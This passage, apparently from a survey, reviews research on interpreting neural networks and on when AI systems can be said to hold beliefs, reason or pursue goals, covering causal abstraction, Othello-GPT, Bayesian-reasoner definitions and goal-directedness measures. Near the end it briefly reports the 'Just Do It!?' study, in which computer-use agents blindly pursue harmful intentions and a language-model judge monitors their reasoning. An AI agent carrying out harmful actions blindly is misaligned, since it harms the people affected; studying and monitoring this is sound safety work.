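- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
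- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild, though rounding in a real network could violate the second. The theorem covers only changes researchers can make by copying values from runs on other inputs, as in the addition example. Roughly, it holds because the activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that make the network produce it.

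Without limits on the mapping between the algorithm and the network, almost any network that is large enough and gives the right answers could be said to carry out the algorithm. This would be a serious problem for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition of inference, which requires a system to contain a logical rule, because a network that had memorised the answers to a set of logic problems could then count as containing modus ponens.

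Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can work in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm finds the repeated name and chooses the other. When they used another neural network as the mapping, the algorithm fitted language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task at all, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

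One reply is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones such as rotations, because later layers can easily read information stored in a linear form. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the fit of a linear mapping also tracked the model's improvement during training more closely than the fit of more complex mappings did. But the restriction could hide real mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2024 study by Csordás and colleagues in which small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, and no rotation can separate the two.

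The other reply is to require that the mapping also work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed this test when the sentences contained names it had not been trained on. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that this explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do next. In their example, a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two answers are the same. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was using a narrower procedure.

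Requiring a mapping to generalise to new inputs is the better safeguard, because it tests the claimed algorithm directly and does not assume that networks store information in any particular form. It cannot give certainty, since a mapping may work on every new input that researchers try and fail on others.

### Features that a network does not use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that even linear mappings can be misleading. They trained a mapping to find a nonsensical rule in the language model Pythia-1b, under which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. Although the model does not follow this rule, swapping the supposed feature changed which verb the model was more likely to produce.

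A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and g has no effect on the verb. Another activation, n, is negative when the network is about to write "is" and positive when it is about to write "are". For "The man next to the counter", both are −1. A researcher could describe the same activations by two new numbers, u = g and v = n − g, so that u is −1 and v is 0. If the researcher then copies u = 1 from a sentence about a woman and keeps v at 0, n rises to 1 and the network writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb only because the researcher held v fixed instead of n.

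The same thing can happen with a more plausible rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Researchers found no such feature using rotations alone, but with a slightly more flexible linear mapping they found one that changed the answers as predicted. When they removed the two dimensions that contained it, however, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems not to need the feature, although other parts of a network can sometimes make up for a missing one.

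*Parasite Features* also describes a way to detect the problem by comparing the direction that separates two kinds of input with the direction that changes the output. The two directions align in a genuine feature, such as the one for singular and plural subjects, but they were at right angles in the two misleading cases.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that many methods for studying networks fit the same general theory, but this weakness does not affect them all equally. It matters most when researchers train a mapping to produce the effect they expect. It affects Wu, Geiger and Millière's result less because they traced variables by copying whole activations. The Texas and California features in Claude came from training that was not designed to produce any particular answer, though Sutter and colleagues suspect that features found this way could also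 combine unrelated directions.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

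The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest of the network. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

These numbers depend on the set-up. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has only four outputs to match. The researchers considered only logic gates, and they judged each circuit by its answers when it ran alone, which does not show that the full network relies on it. When they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Larger networks had more explanations. In a network that distinguished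 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Nobody can count all the circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at that scale should explain why. They also consider the view that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling a network, so having several does no harm. But which explanation is right can matter for questions about reasoning. If one explanation of a model contains a logical rule and another contains a list of special cases, some definitions will count the model as a reasoner only under the first.

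### The board in Othello-GPT

Even when interventions confirm that a network uses a variable, they may not show how the network computes it. In the game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board or telling it the rules.

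Their probes could nevertheless read the state of each square from the activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network tended to predict moves legal on that board. The probes were non-linear, but Geiger, Harding and Icard note that later work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) called into question whether they had to be. Linear probes worked once the researchers labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

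This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong found that much of this representation comes from many local rules, each covering a few squares. One such rule might be that if b4 is black, c4 is white and White has just played on a4, then b4 becomes white. So the network may not have learned the general rules of the game and applied them after each move.

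Researchers cannot tell these accounts apart by replacing the network's representation of the board, because the predicted moves should change in the same way whether the network computes that representation from one general rule or from hundreds of local ones. They have to intervene on the steps that produce the representation, or find unusual positions that the local rules do not cover.

The network can therefore match both the algorithm "work out the board, then choose a legal move" and a more detailed algorithm made of local rules. For Nwadike and colleagues' definition, it matters that the prediction depends on the board as an intermediate result. The way the network computes the board fares less well under Shea's distinction, since a rule that applies only to a4, b4 and c4 is closer to a content-specific association than to a general procedure.

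Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong, which gives researchers another test. If Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, they can check whether its activations also represent the wrong board, and whether correcting that represented board corrects the move. If so, the error probably came from a misrepresented position rather than a general failure of prediction.

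### Graphs and surfaces

Some researchers have looked for patterns in the activations over a whole chain of thought, rather than testing a particular algorithm. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for each line of a model's reasoning and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. Some clusters corresponded to simple operations such as addition, and one to lines in which the model wrote "wait". Drawing an arrow from each line's cluster to the next line's gives a graph of the model's path.

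A 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 returned to earlier clusters about five times per problem, far more often than the base model, and its paths covered greater distances than the base model's. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that these features help it reason. But reasoning models also write longer chains, which have more chances to return to an earlier cluster. If each line fell into one of the 200 clusters at random, a chain of ten lines would return to an earlier cluster about one time in six, and a chain of 50 lines almost always would. A return also does not show that the model is checking its work, since it may be doing another addition.

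Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, found that although a model's activations can vary in thousands of dimensions, during reasoning they often stayed close to a surface with fewer than ten. Models whose surfaces had fewer dimensions did not always reason better, so the researchers combined the number of dimensions with measures of the amount of information on the surface and the variety of the model's word vectors. The resulting score ranked models in nearly the same order as standard reasoning benchmarks, with correlations above 0.9, although it was calculated without correct answers.

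Such a score could be useful for comparing models, and both descriptions cover stretches of text that are too long for current circuit methods. Neither correlation supports the claim in Ma and colleagues' title that reasoning emerges from these surfaces. Better models differ from worse ones in many ways, and the shape of their activations could be a by-product of whatever makes them better. To help settle this, researchers could push the activations off the surface, push them equally far along it, and compare how often the model still reaches the right answer in each case. They would also need a hypothesis about what positions on the surface represent, as Shai and colleagues had when they predicted the fractal of belief states before looking for it in a network.

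## When a machine can be described as holding and updating beliefs

Boghossian's definition of inference applies only to systems that have beliefs, so a language model can meet it only if something in the model counts as a belief. Shai and colleagues assumed that a network's activations can count as beliefs when they read them as probabilities for hidden states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* defines when such a reading is consistent for any system that changes state in response to inputs.

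### A counter that tracks a coin

In this definition, which does not yet refer to beliefs, a machine consists of a set of states, a set of inputs and an update kernel γ. The kernel gives the probability γ(y′ | y, s) that the machine moves from state y to state y′ when it receives the input s.

An interpretation adds a set of hypotheses about the world and two more kernels. The model, φ(s | h), gives the probability of the input s if the hypothesis h is true. The interpretation map, ψ(h | y), gives the degree of belief in h that we assign to the state y. Together they give the probability with which the machine, so interpreted, expects each input:

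q(s | y) = Σₕ ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h)

The interpretation is consistent if, for every hypothesis and input,

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = q(s | y) × ψ(h | y′) whenever γ(y′ | y, s) > 0

For an interpretation to be consistent, the old belief in a hypothesis times the probability of the input under that hypothesis must equal the expected probability of the input, q(s | y), times the new belief. Dividing both sides by q(s | y) gives Bayes' rule. A reasoner is a machine together with one consistent interpretation.

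One of the paper's examples is a counter whose state, d, is the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. Suppose we interpret it as judging whether the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3, starting from even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so d stands for odds of 2ᵈ to 1. If d = 3, the odds are 8 to 1, which is a belief of 8/9 that the coin favours heads.

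We can check the equation for one more head. The left side is 8/9 × 2/3 = 16/27. The expected probability of heads is 8/9 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/3 = 17/27, and the new belief, at d = 4, is 16/17. The right side is their product, which is also 16/27.

Other interpretations fit the counter equally well. If the two possible biases are 0.9 and 0.1, each head multiplies the odds by 9, and d = 3 stands for a belief of 729/730. The starting odds can also be chosen freely. If the biases are 2/3 and 1/3 but the odds start at 1 to 8, d = 3 stands for a belief of 1/2. The counter's dynamics don't determine which interpretation is correct. The paper leaves open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could do so.

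The counter's dynamics do rule out some interpretations. For example, we cannot describe the counter as updating a belief about whether the coin has a bias of 0.9 or is fair. A head followed by a tail returns the counter to the state it started from, so the belief would have to return to its old value. But that sequence has a probability of 0.09 with the biased coin and 0.25 with the fair one, so the odds in favour of bias should fall to 36% of their old value.

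Consistent beliefs can be false, because the equation does not include the real environment. The counter would still be a consistent reasoner about a coin if someone connected it to a turnstile, so that it added 1 for each person who entered and subtracted 1 for each person who left. The equation also places no limit on what a reasoner believes after an input it considered impossible. If a reasoner is certain that a coin has two heads and then receives a tail, any new belief is consistent.

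Noise causes a different problem. If any state could follow any other on any input, the same observation could lead to any of them, so all states would have to stand for the same belief. The paper calls such an interpretation trivial. Strictly speaking, this might apply to a real computer, because a hardware fault could conceivably turn any state into any other. We therefore have to ignore very rare faults to apply the definition to computers.

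### A machine that stores everything

The definition constrains the counter because different histories lead to the same state. Three heads give d = 3, and so do four heads and a tail, so both histories must produce the same belief. A language model whose context window is not yet full stores its whole input. If we treat the text so far as the machine's state and each new token as an input, the update adds the token to the text, and no two histories lead to the same state. The paper does not discuss language models, but its definition implies that such a machine is consistent with every model of the world.

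Choose any hypotheses, any starting probabilities p(h), and any model φ that gives every token a positive probability. For a text s₁…sₙ, define

w(h, s₁…sₙ) = p(h) × φ(s₁ | h) × … × φ(sₙ | h)

ψ(h | s₁…sₙ) = w(h, s₁…sₙ) / W(s₁…sₙ)

where W is the sum of w over all hypotheses. When a token s arrives, the only possible next state is s₁…sₙs. Multiplying the old belief by φ(s | h) adds one factor to w, so the left side of the consistency equation is

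w(h, s₁…sₙs) / W(s₁…sₙ)

Summing this over all hypotheses gives the expected probability of s, which is W(s₁…sₙs) / W(s₁…sₙ). The new belief is w(h, s₁…sₙs) / W(s₁…sₙs). When we multiply the two, W(s₁…sₙs) cancels and leaves the left side of the equation, so it holds whatever p and φ we chose. A similar argument works if the world changes over time, because only one path leads to each state, and we can update the belief by Bayes' rule at each step along it.

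A language model with room left in its context window is therefore a consistent reasoner about a coin, next week's weather or a horse race, under any theory of how these things affect text. A file that records what someone types is one too. The interpretation map alone produces this result, as it did when Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm to language models with random weights. The existence of a consistent interpretation is thus no evidence that a language model reasons, and the definition needs further constraints before we can learn anything about a language model from it.

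Once the window is full, the definition becomes too strict. For example, if a window of three tokens, each H or T, holds HHH and another H arrives, the state stays the same, although the odds that the coin favours heads should rise. No consistent map can therefore assign HHH an uncertain belief about the coin's bias. Because the definition requires exact updating, it also excludes the approximate inference from a short window that Dai and colleagues found in language models. The paper suggests that similar equations should exist for approximate inference.

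Researchers could narrow the choice of interpretations by allowing only simple maps, such as the linear ones that Shai and colleagues used. They could also consider a system's history. Millière and Buckner describe theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. They cite Mollo and Millière's 2025 argument that training on human preferences can select a language model's internal states because they help it give factually accurate answers. If so, a state that helps a model get geography right would be about geography and not a horse race, even if a consistent map links it to one.

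### Adding goals

A reasoner in this sense has beliefs but does not act on them. Biehl and Virgo extend the definition to machines with outputs, and propose to call a machine an agent if it comes with an interpretation as the solution to a decision problem. The interpretation now includes a reward for each action in each state of the world, and the model of the world can depend on the machine's actions. The beliefs must still update by Bayes' rule. In addition, the machine's output in each state, ω(y), must be the best action given the belief assigned to that state:

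ω(y) = π*(ψ(y))

Here π* is the optimal policy. For each belief, it gives the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The machine never observes the rewards, and they need not exist outside the interpretation. To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo build one from the known solution to a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978. Its state is a probability, and it takes one action when that probability is below 0.1188 and another when it is above.

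Requiring the right actions limits how a machine can be described, but different combinations of beliefs and goals can still lead to the same actions. Suppose the coin counter also bets that the coin favours heads whenever d is at least 3, and passes otherwise. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses x, so betting pays on average when the odds that the coin favours heads are better than x to 1.

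| Possible biases | Odds at d = 2 | Odds at d = 3 | A loss x for which the counter's bets are optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 or 1/3 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 81 to 1 | 729 to 1 | 100 |

We can describe the counter as fairly confident and facing a moderate loss, or as almost certain and facing a huge loss. Both descriptions fit its states and actions exactly.

### Descriptions that fit any behaviour

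In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system without reference to its internal states, using only the probability of each action after every possible history of inputs and actions. They take inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In their framework, the observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system cannot see. If no other behaviour is more likely to produce at least one success, the observer may describe the system as believing that it is in that environment and having success as its goal.

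Every system has at least one description of this kind, though it may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines a "doom environment" as one where success never occurs. Every behaviour there has the same success probability, zero, so every behaviour is optimal. We could therefore describe a chatbot, a thermostat or a roulette wheel as believing that nothing it does will help. This description is trivial because it fits all behaviour equally well, so we can't use it to predict what the system will do.

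A description is more informative if only one behaviour is optimal under it, because we can then use it to predict what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with such a description are exactly the deterministic ones, whose past inputs and actions always determine their next action.

Random behaviour is never the only optimal behaviour. If a system turns left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7, its chance of success is 0.3 times that of a system that always turns left plus 0.7 times that of one that always turns right. This weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two chances, so one of the deterministic systems does at least as well.

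For any deterministic system, the researchers construct an environment that rewards exactly what that system does. The environment sends random inputs and produces a success with probability 3/4 at each step, but once a system departs from the prescribed behaviour, no later success is possible. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, while one that departs at the first step succeeds with probability 3/4, and one that departs at the second with probability 15/16. The probability at each step must be less than 1, because if success were guaranteed at the first step, the system's later behaviour would not matter.

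This description predicts everything the system does, but only because the behaviour is built into it. We could use it to say that a rock lies still because it believes moving would ruin its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations will rarely if ever be useful, and acknowledge that they cannot yet use their framework to identify better ones.

For a language model, the result depends on the temperature setting. If the program always picks the most likely token, the model is deterministic, so there is an environment for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. At a temperature of 1, the model is random and no such environment exists. The network and its weights are the same in both cases, so whether such an environment exists is a poor guide to whether a model has beliefs and goals.

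The result can change if we compare a system only with others that have the same limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed any. If he behaves deterministically, he either takes the first exit or never leaves. If he leaves at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Random behaviour is therefore the only optimal behaviour among drivers without memory. The researchers suspect that limits of this kind could help to separate useful descriptions from useless ones.

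In their framework, the beliefs we ascribe to a system can also depend on how we describe its goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded without knowing it, in which case only action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it has not, in which case it needs action B. It should therefore choose B. We can describe the system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call "value-laden filtering". Or we can redefine the goal so that success can occur only once. The beliefs then update by the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, and the system chooses B although it thinks it has probably succeeded already.

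The most important limitation for the study of reasoning is that these beliefs concern only how the world is. In McGregor and colleagues' example, someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework cannot represent this difference, because both statements describe the same state of the world. The definition of a Bayesian reasoner has the same limitation, since its hypotheses are also possible states of the world. Multiplying seven by seven, or working out what follows from premises one already accepts, would not change such a belief. A "reasoner" in this sense learns from evidence, so the definition excludes much of what reasoning models do when they solve a mathematical problem.

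### Looking for beliefs in language models

Philosophers who study real language models have proposed stricter conditions. According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require an internal state to meet four conditions before it counts as a belief-like representation:

- Accuracy: the state tracks the truth.
- Coherence: it is logically and semantically consistent with the model's other such states.
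- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state to guide its output.

A file that records what someone types cannot meet the use condition, because it has no output. The uniformity condition prevents researchers from choosing a new interpretation map for every subject. Accuracy makes sense as a condition on measurement, although it may seem too demanding because people have false beliefs and the counter at the turnstile was consistently wrong. If the decoded states did not match the truth even on easy questions, researchers would have little reason to think they had found the model's beliefs.

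Herrmann and Levinstein argue that current methods do not meet this standard. In a separate 2024 paper, they tested probes that other researchers had proposed for determining whether a statement is true from a model's activations. Probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

A probe that ignores the word "not" could do badly on negated statements. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of the original statements, including "Paris is in France". If it gives every negation the same label as its original, so that "Paris is not in France" is also labelled true, it will classify only 10% of the negations correctly. Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned to recognise simple, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

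This is strong evidence that those probes did not measure belief, but much weaker evidence that the models had no beliefs, because a better probe might find a representation of truth that also works for negations. In another 2024 paper that Millière and Buckner cite, Goldstein and Levinstein find good reason to think that language models have internal representations of the world, but question whether these are stable enough to be beliefs, since a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

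Degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, are harder still to measure. Keeling and Street (2025), as Millière and Buckner report, find problems with all three of the usual methods:

- Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. But it generates its reply by random draws, so it may write 80% on one run and 60% on the next.
- They can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. But the result depends on the temperature, which the user can change.
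- They can read the token probabilities directly. But these are probabilities of words, and a credence concerns a proposition. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "The" a probability of 0.4, the second may be the start of "The capital is Canberra" or of something else.

When answers are short and fixed, researchers could reduce the last problem by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to express the same answer. But a high probability for a sentence may reflect how often people write it. A base model that continues a text full of popular misconceptions should give false statements a high probability, even if it represents them as false.

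An earlier experiment avoided many of these difficulties by using an artificial language. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) trained small language models on texts about the order of 200 objects. Each sentence stated that one object came before or after another, so there were only two ways to express each fact. The researchers could therefore check the models' degrees of belief against strict rules. For example, a model that is 90% confident that a comes before b, and 90% confident that b comes before c, must be at least 80% confident that a comes before c.

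The models broke such rules after their initial training, even when each training text was consistent on its own. Betz and Richardson mention a possible reason, which resembles a paradox of majority voting. Suppose one text puts three objects in the order a, b, c, another in the order b, c, a, and a third in the order c, a, b. Two of the three texts put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that accepts whatever most texts support will then have beliefs that cannot all be true.

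Betz and Richardson next had the models write texts that expressed their current beliefs, and trained them further on those texts. The models' degrees of belief became more coherent. When the researchers introduced new evidence and continued this self-training, the models also adjusted related beliefs, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without self-training, they did not keep their beliefs coherent in this way. The researchers conclude that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents, which hold beliefs and revise them rationally.

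The experiment supports this for a very simple language, with no words for "not", "and" or "if". Self-training changes a model's weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. A model that learns something during a conversation has to store it in the conversation's text and its own activations, and Betz and Richardson's result does not show whether beliefs stored this way would also become coherent.

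## Goal-directedness and autonomy

McGregor and colleagues proved that one can describe any system as having some goal. Saying that a chess program wants to win is therefore informative only if it explains the program's moves better than other descriptions do. Researchers have based several definitions of goal-directedness on this idea. Autonomy needs its own definitions, because a system can effectively pursue a goal that someone else chose for it.

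### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

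Here G is the probability that the agent explanations give to the behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, and D is the corresponding average over the possible devices. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. The device explanations give it a move for each of 24 combinations of its last move and what is in front of it.

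When the triangle ran in circles, the method clearly classified it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because that balloon was hard to reach. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, and the method gave "device" a 92% probability.

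A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that mastered Go in 2016, contains a network that can choose good moves without search. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. By this definition, a learned policy can be as much an agent as a system that searches.

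### Acting differently when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper argues that a method which considers only what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does not meet the definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

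In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

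Suppose a researcher changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, which swaps the two probabilities. The mouse is an agent if it finds this out and starts choosing left, but not if it goes right whatever happens, even though going right used to be the best choice.

A thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when its actions have different consequences. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to new consequences but the trained network, whose weights no longer change, generally does not.

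A language model's weights are fixed during use, but it can adapt to the text it reads. For example, it might press the other key after a user writes that the "up" and "down" keys have been swapped. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent and accept that language models adapt to context. They take a less favorable view of the models' grasp of consequences, which they describe as correlations between prompts and responses. A model might well meet the definition for some tasks and not for others.

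### Scoring how well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. Let U(d, s) be the usefulness for some goal of choosing d in situation s. A system that pursues the goal with rationality β would choose d with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / (the sum of this expression over all options)

At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of the real system, whose policy is π, is

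MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and E_π is the average over the choices the system really makes. In words, we pick the β that best predicts those choices and ask how much better it predicts them than a random guess would. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

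The simplest case is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Never | −∞ | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

For a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the top score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

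The goal-directedness score depends on how hard the goal is. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target area in a 4 × 10 grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because more policies would now succeed. The score stayed high when the algorithm searched for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those.

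A deterministic system gets the maximum goal-directedness score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. The goal has to concern an effect of the text, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests.

### Missing cheese and reference frames

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples removes the cheese that a mouse might be searching for. Every mouse then scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering about. The same happens if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues reasonably answer that the score measures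 how much evidence the behaviour provides. If the mouse's choices make no difference, the researcher has to test it in a setting where they do.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. The same problem arose in the cliff experiment, where the agent's behaviour fitted the narrow goal better than the real one. New situations can rule out some candidate goals, but a researcher can always think of more. This is a good reason to doubt that behaviour can identify a system's exact goal, but a weaker reason to doubt that the system has a goal at all, since a mouse that runs after cheese in every new maze is goal-directed whichever of these goals it has.

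Other agents cause a further difficulty. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases in principle, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. On a common account of agency, a system must have a boundary, originate its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer:

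- The observer has to decide where the system ends. A random number generator, for example, can be part of a learning program or part of its surroundings.
- Whether a system originates an action depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have that as its goal, so the observer needs a standard for meaningful goals.
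- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The dependence on the frame seems clear, because Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat changes when its designers count as part of the system. But this dependence does not make the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues claim. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a police officer has good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain behaviour.

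### Tests on language models

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. Its method is to measure those abilities separately, estimate how well a model that fully used them would do on a larger task, and compare the estimate with the actual result. For example, a model that gets each of two subtasks right 90% of the time when it does them separately should succeed about 81% of the time on a task that requires both. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, its errors on the subtasks do not explain the gap between 81% and 50%.

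Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on the four main tasks. Some of this shortfall may reflect a missing ability rather than unwillingness, because combining abilities can itself be an ability. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could recall each of two facts but failed to combine them, and that failure does not look like unwillingness.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) examines the opposite fault, in which agents that operate a computer pursue a goal blindly. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent showed the undesired intention and whether it fully carried it out. An agent that tried to do something harmful but could not find the right button would look safe if the judge considered only the outcome.

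Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how gpt-oss-20b moved through grids with walls, presented as text. The text showed the whole grid, and the model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The researchers gave it ten attempts at each of 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model made optimal moves less often on larger grids and on those with more walls. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant change in performance.

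These results fit Kenton and colleagues' definition fairly well, because the model changed its route when the goal moved. A test closer to the definition would change what the moves do, for example by making "left" move the model to the right, and tell the model about the change.

The researchers then added a key to some of the grids:

| What the key did | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
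| Opened a door that blocked the way | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing, as there was no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Nothing, but it lay on one of two equally short routes | 71.4% | 67.3% |

The model handled the necessary subgoal perfectly, but it also tended to move towards a key it didn't need. In the grids with no door, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. With two equally short routes, a model unaffected by the key should pick it up about half the time. The model may have learned from games and stories that keys are worth having. On an identical grid without the key, it reached the goal 75.5% of the time, but with 100 pairs of runs, the small difference from its success rate with the key could easily be due to chance.

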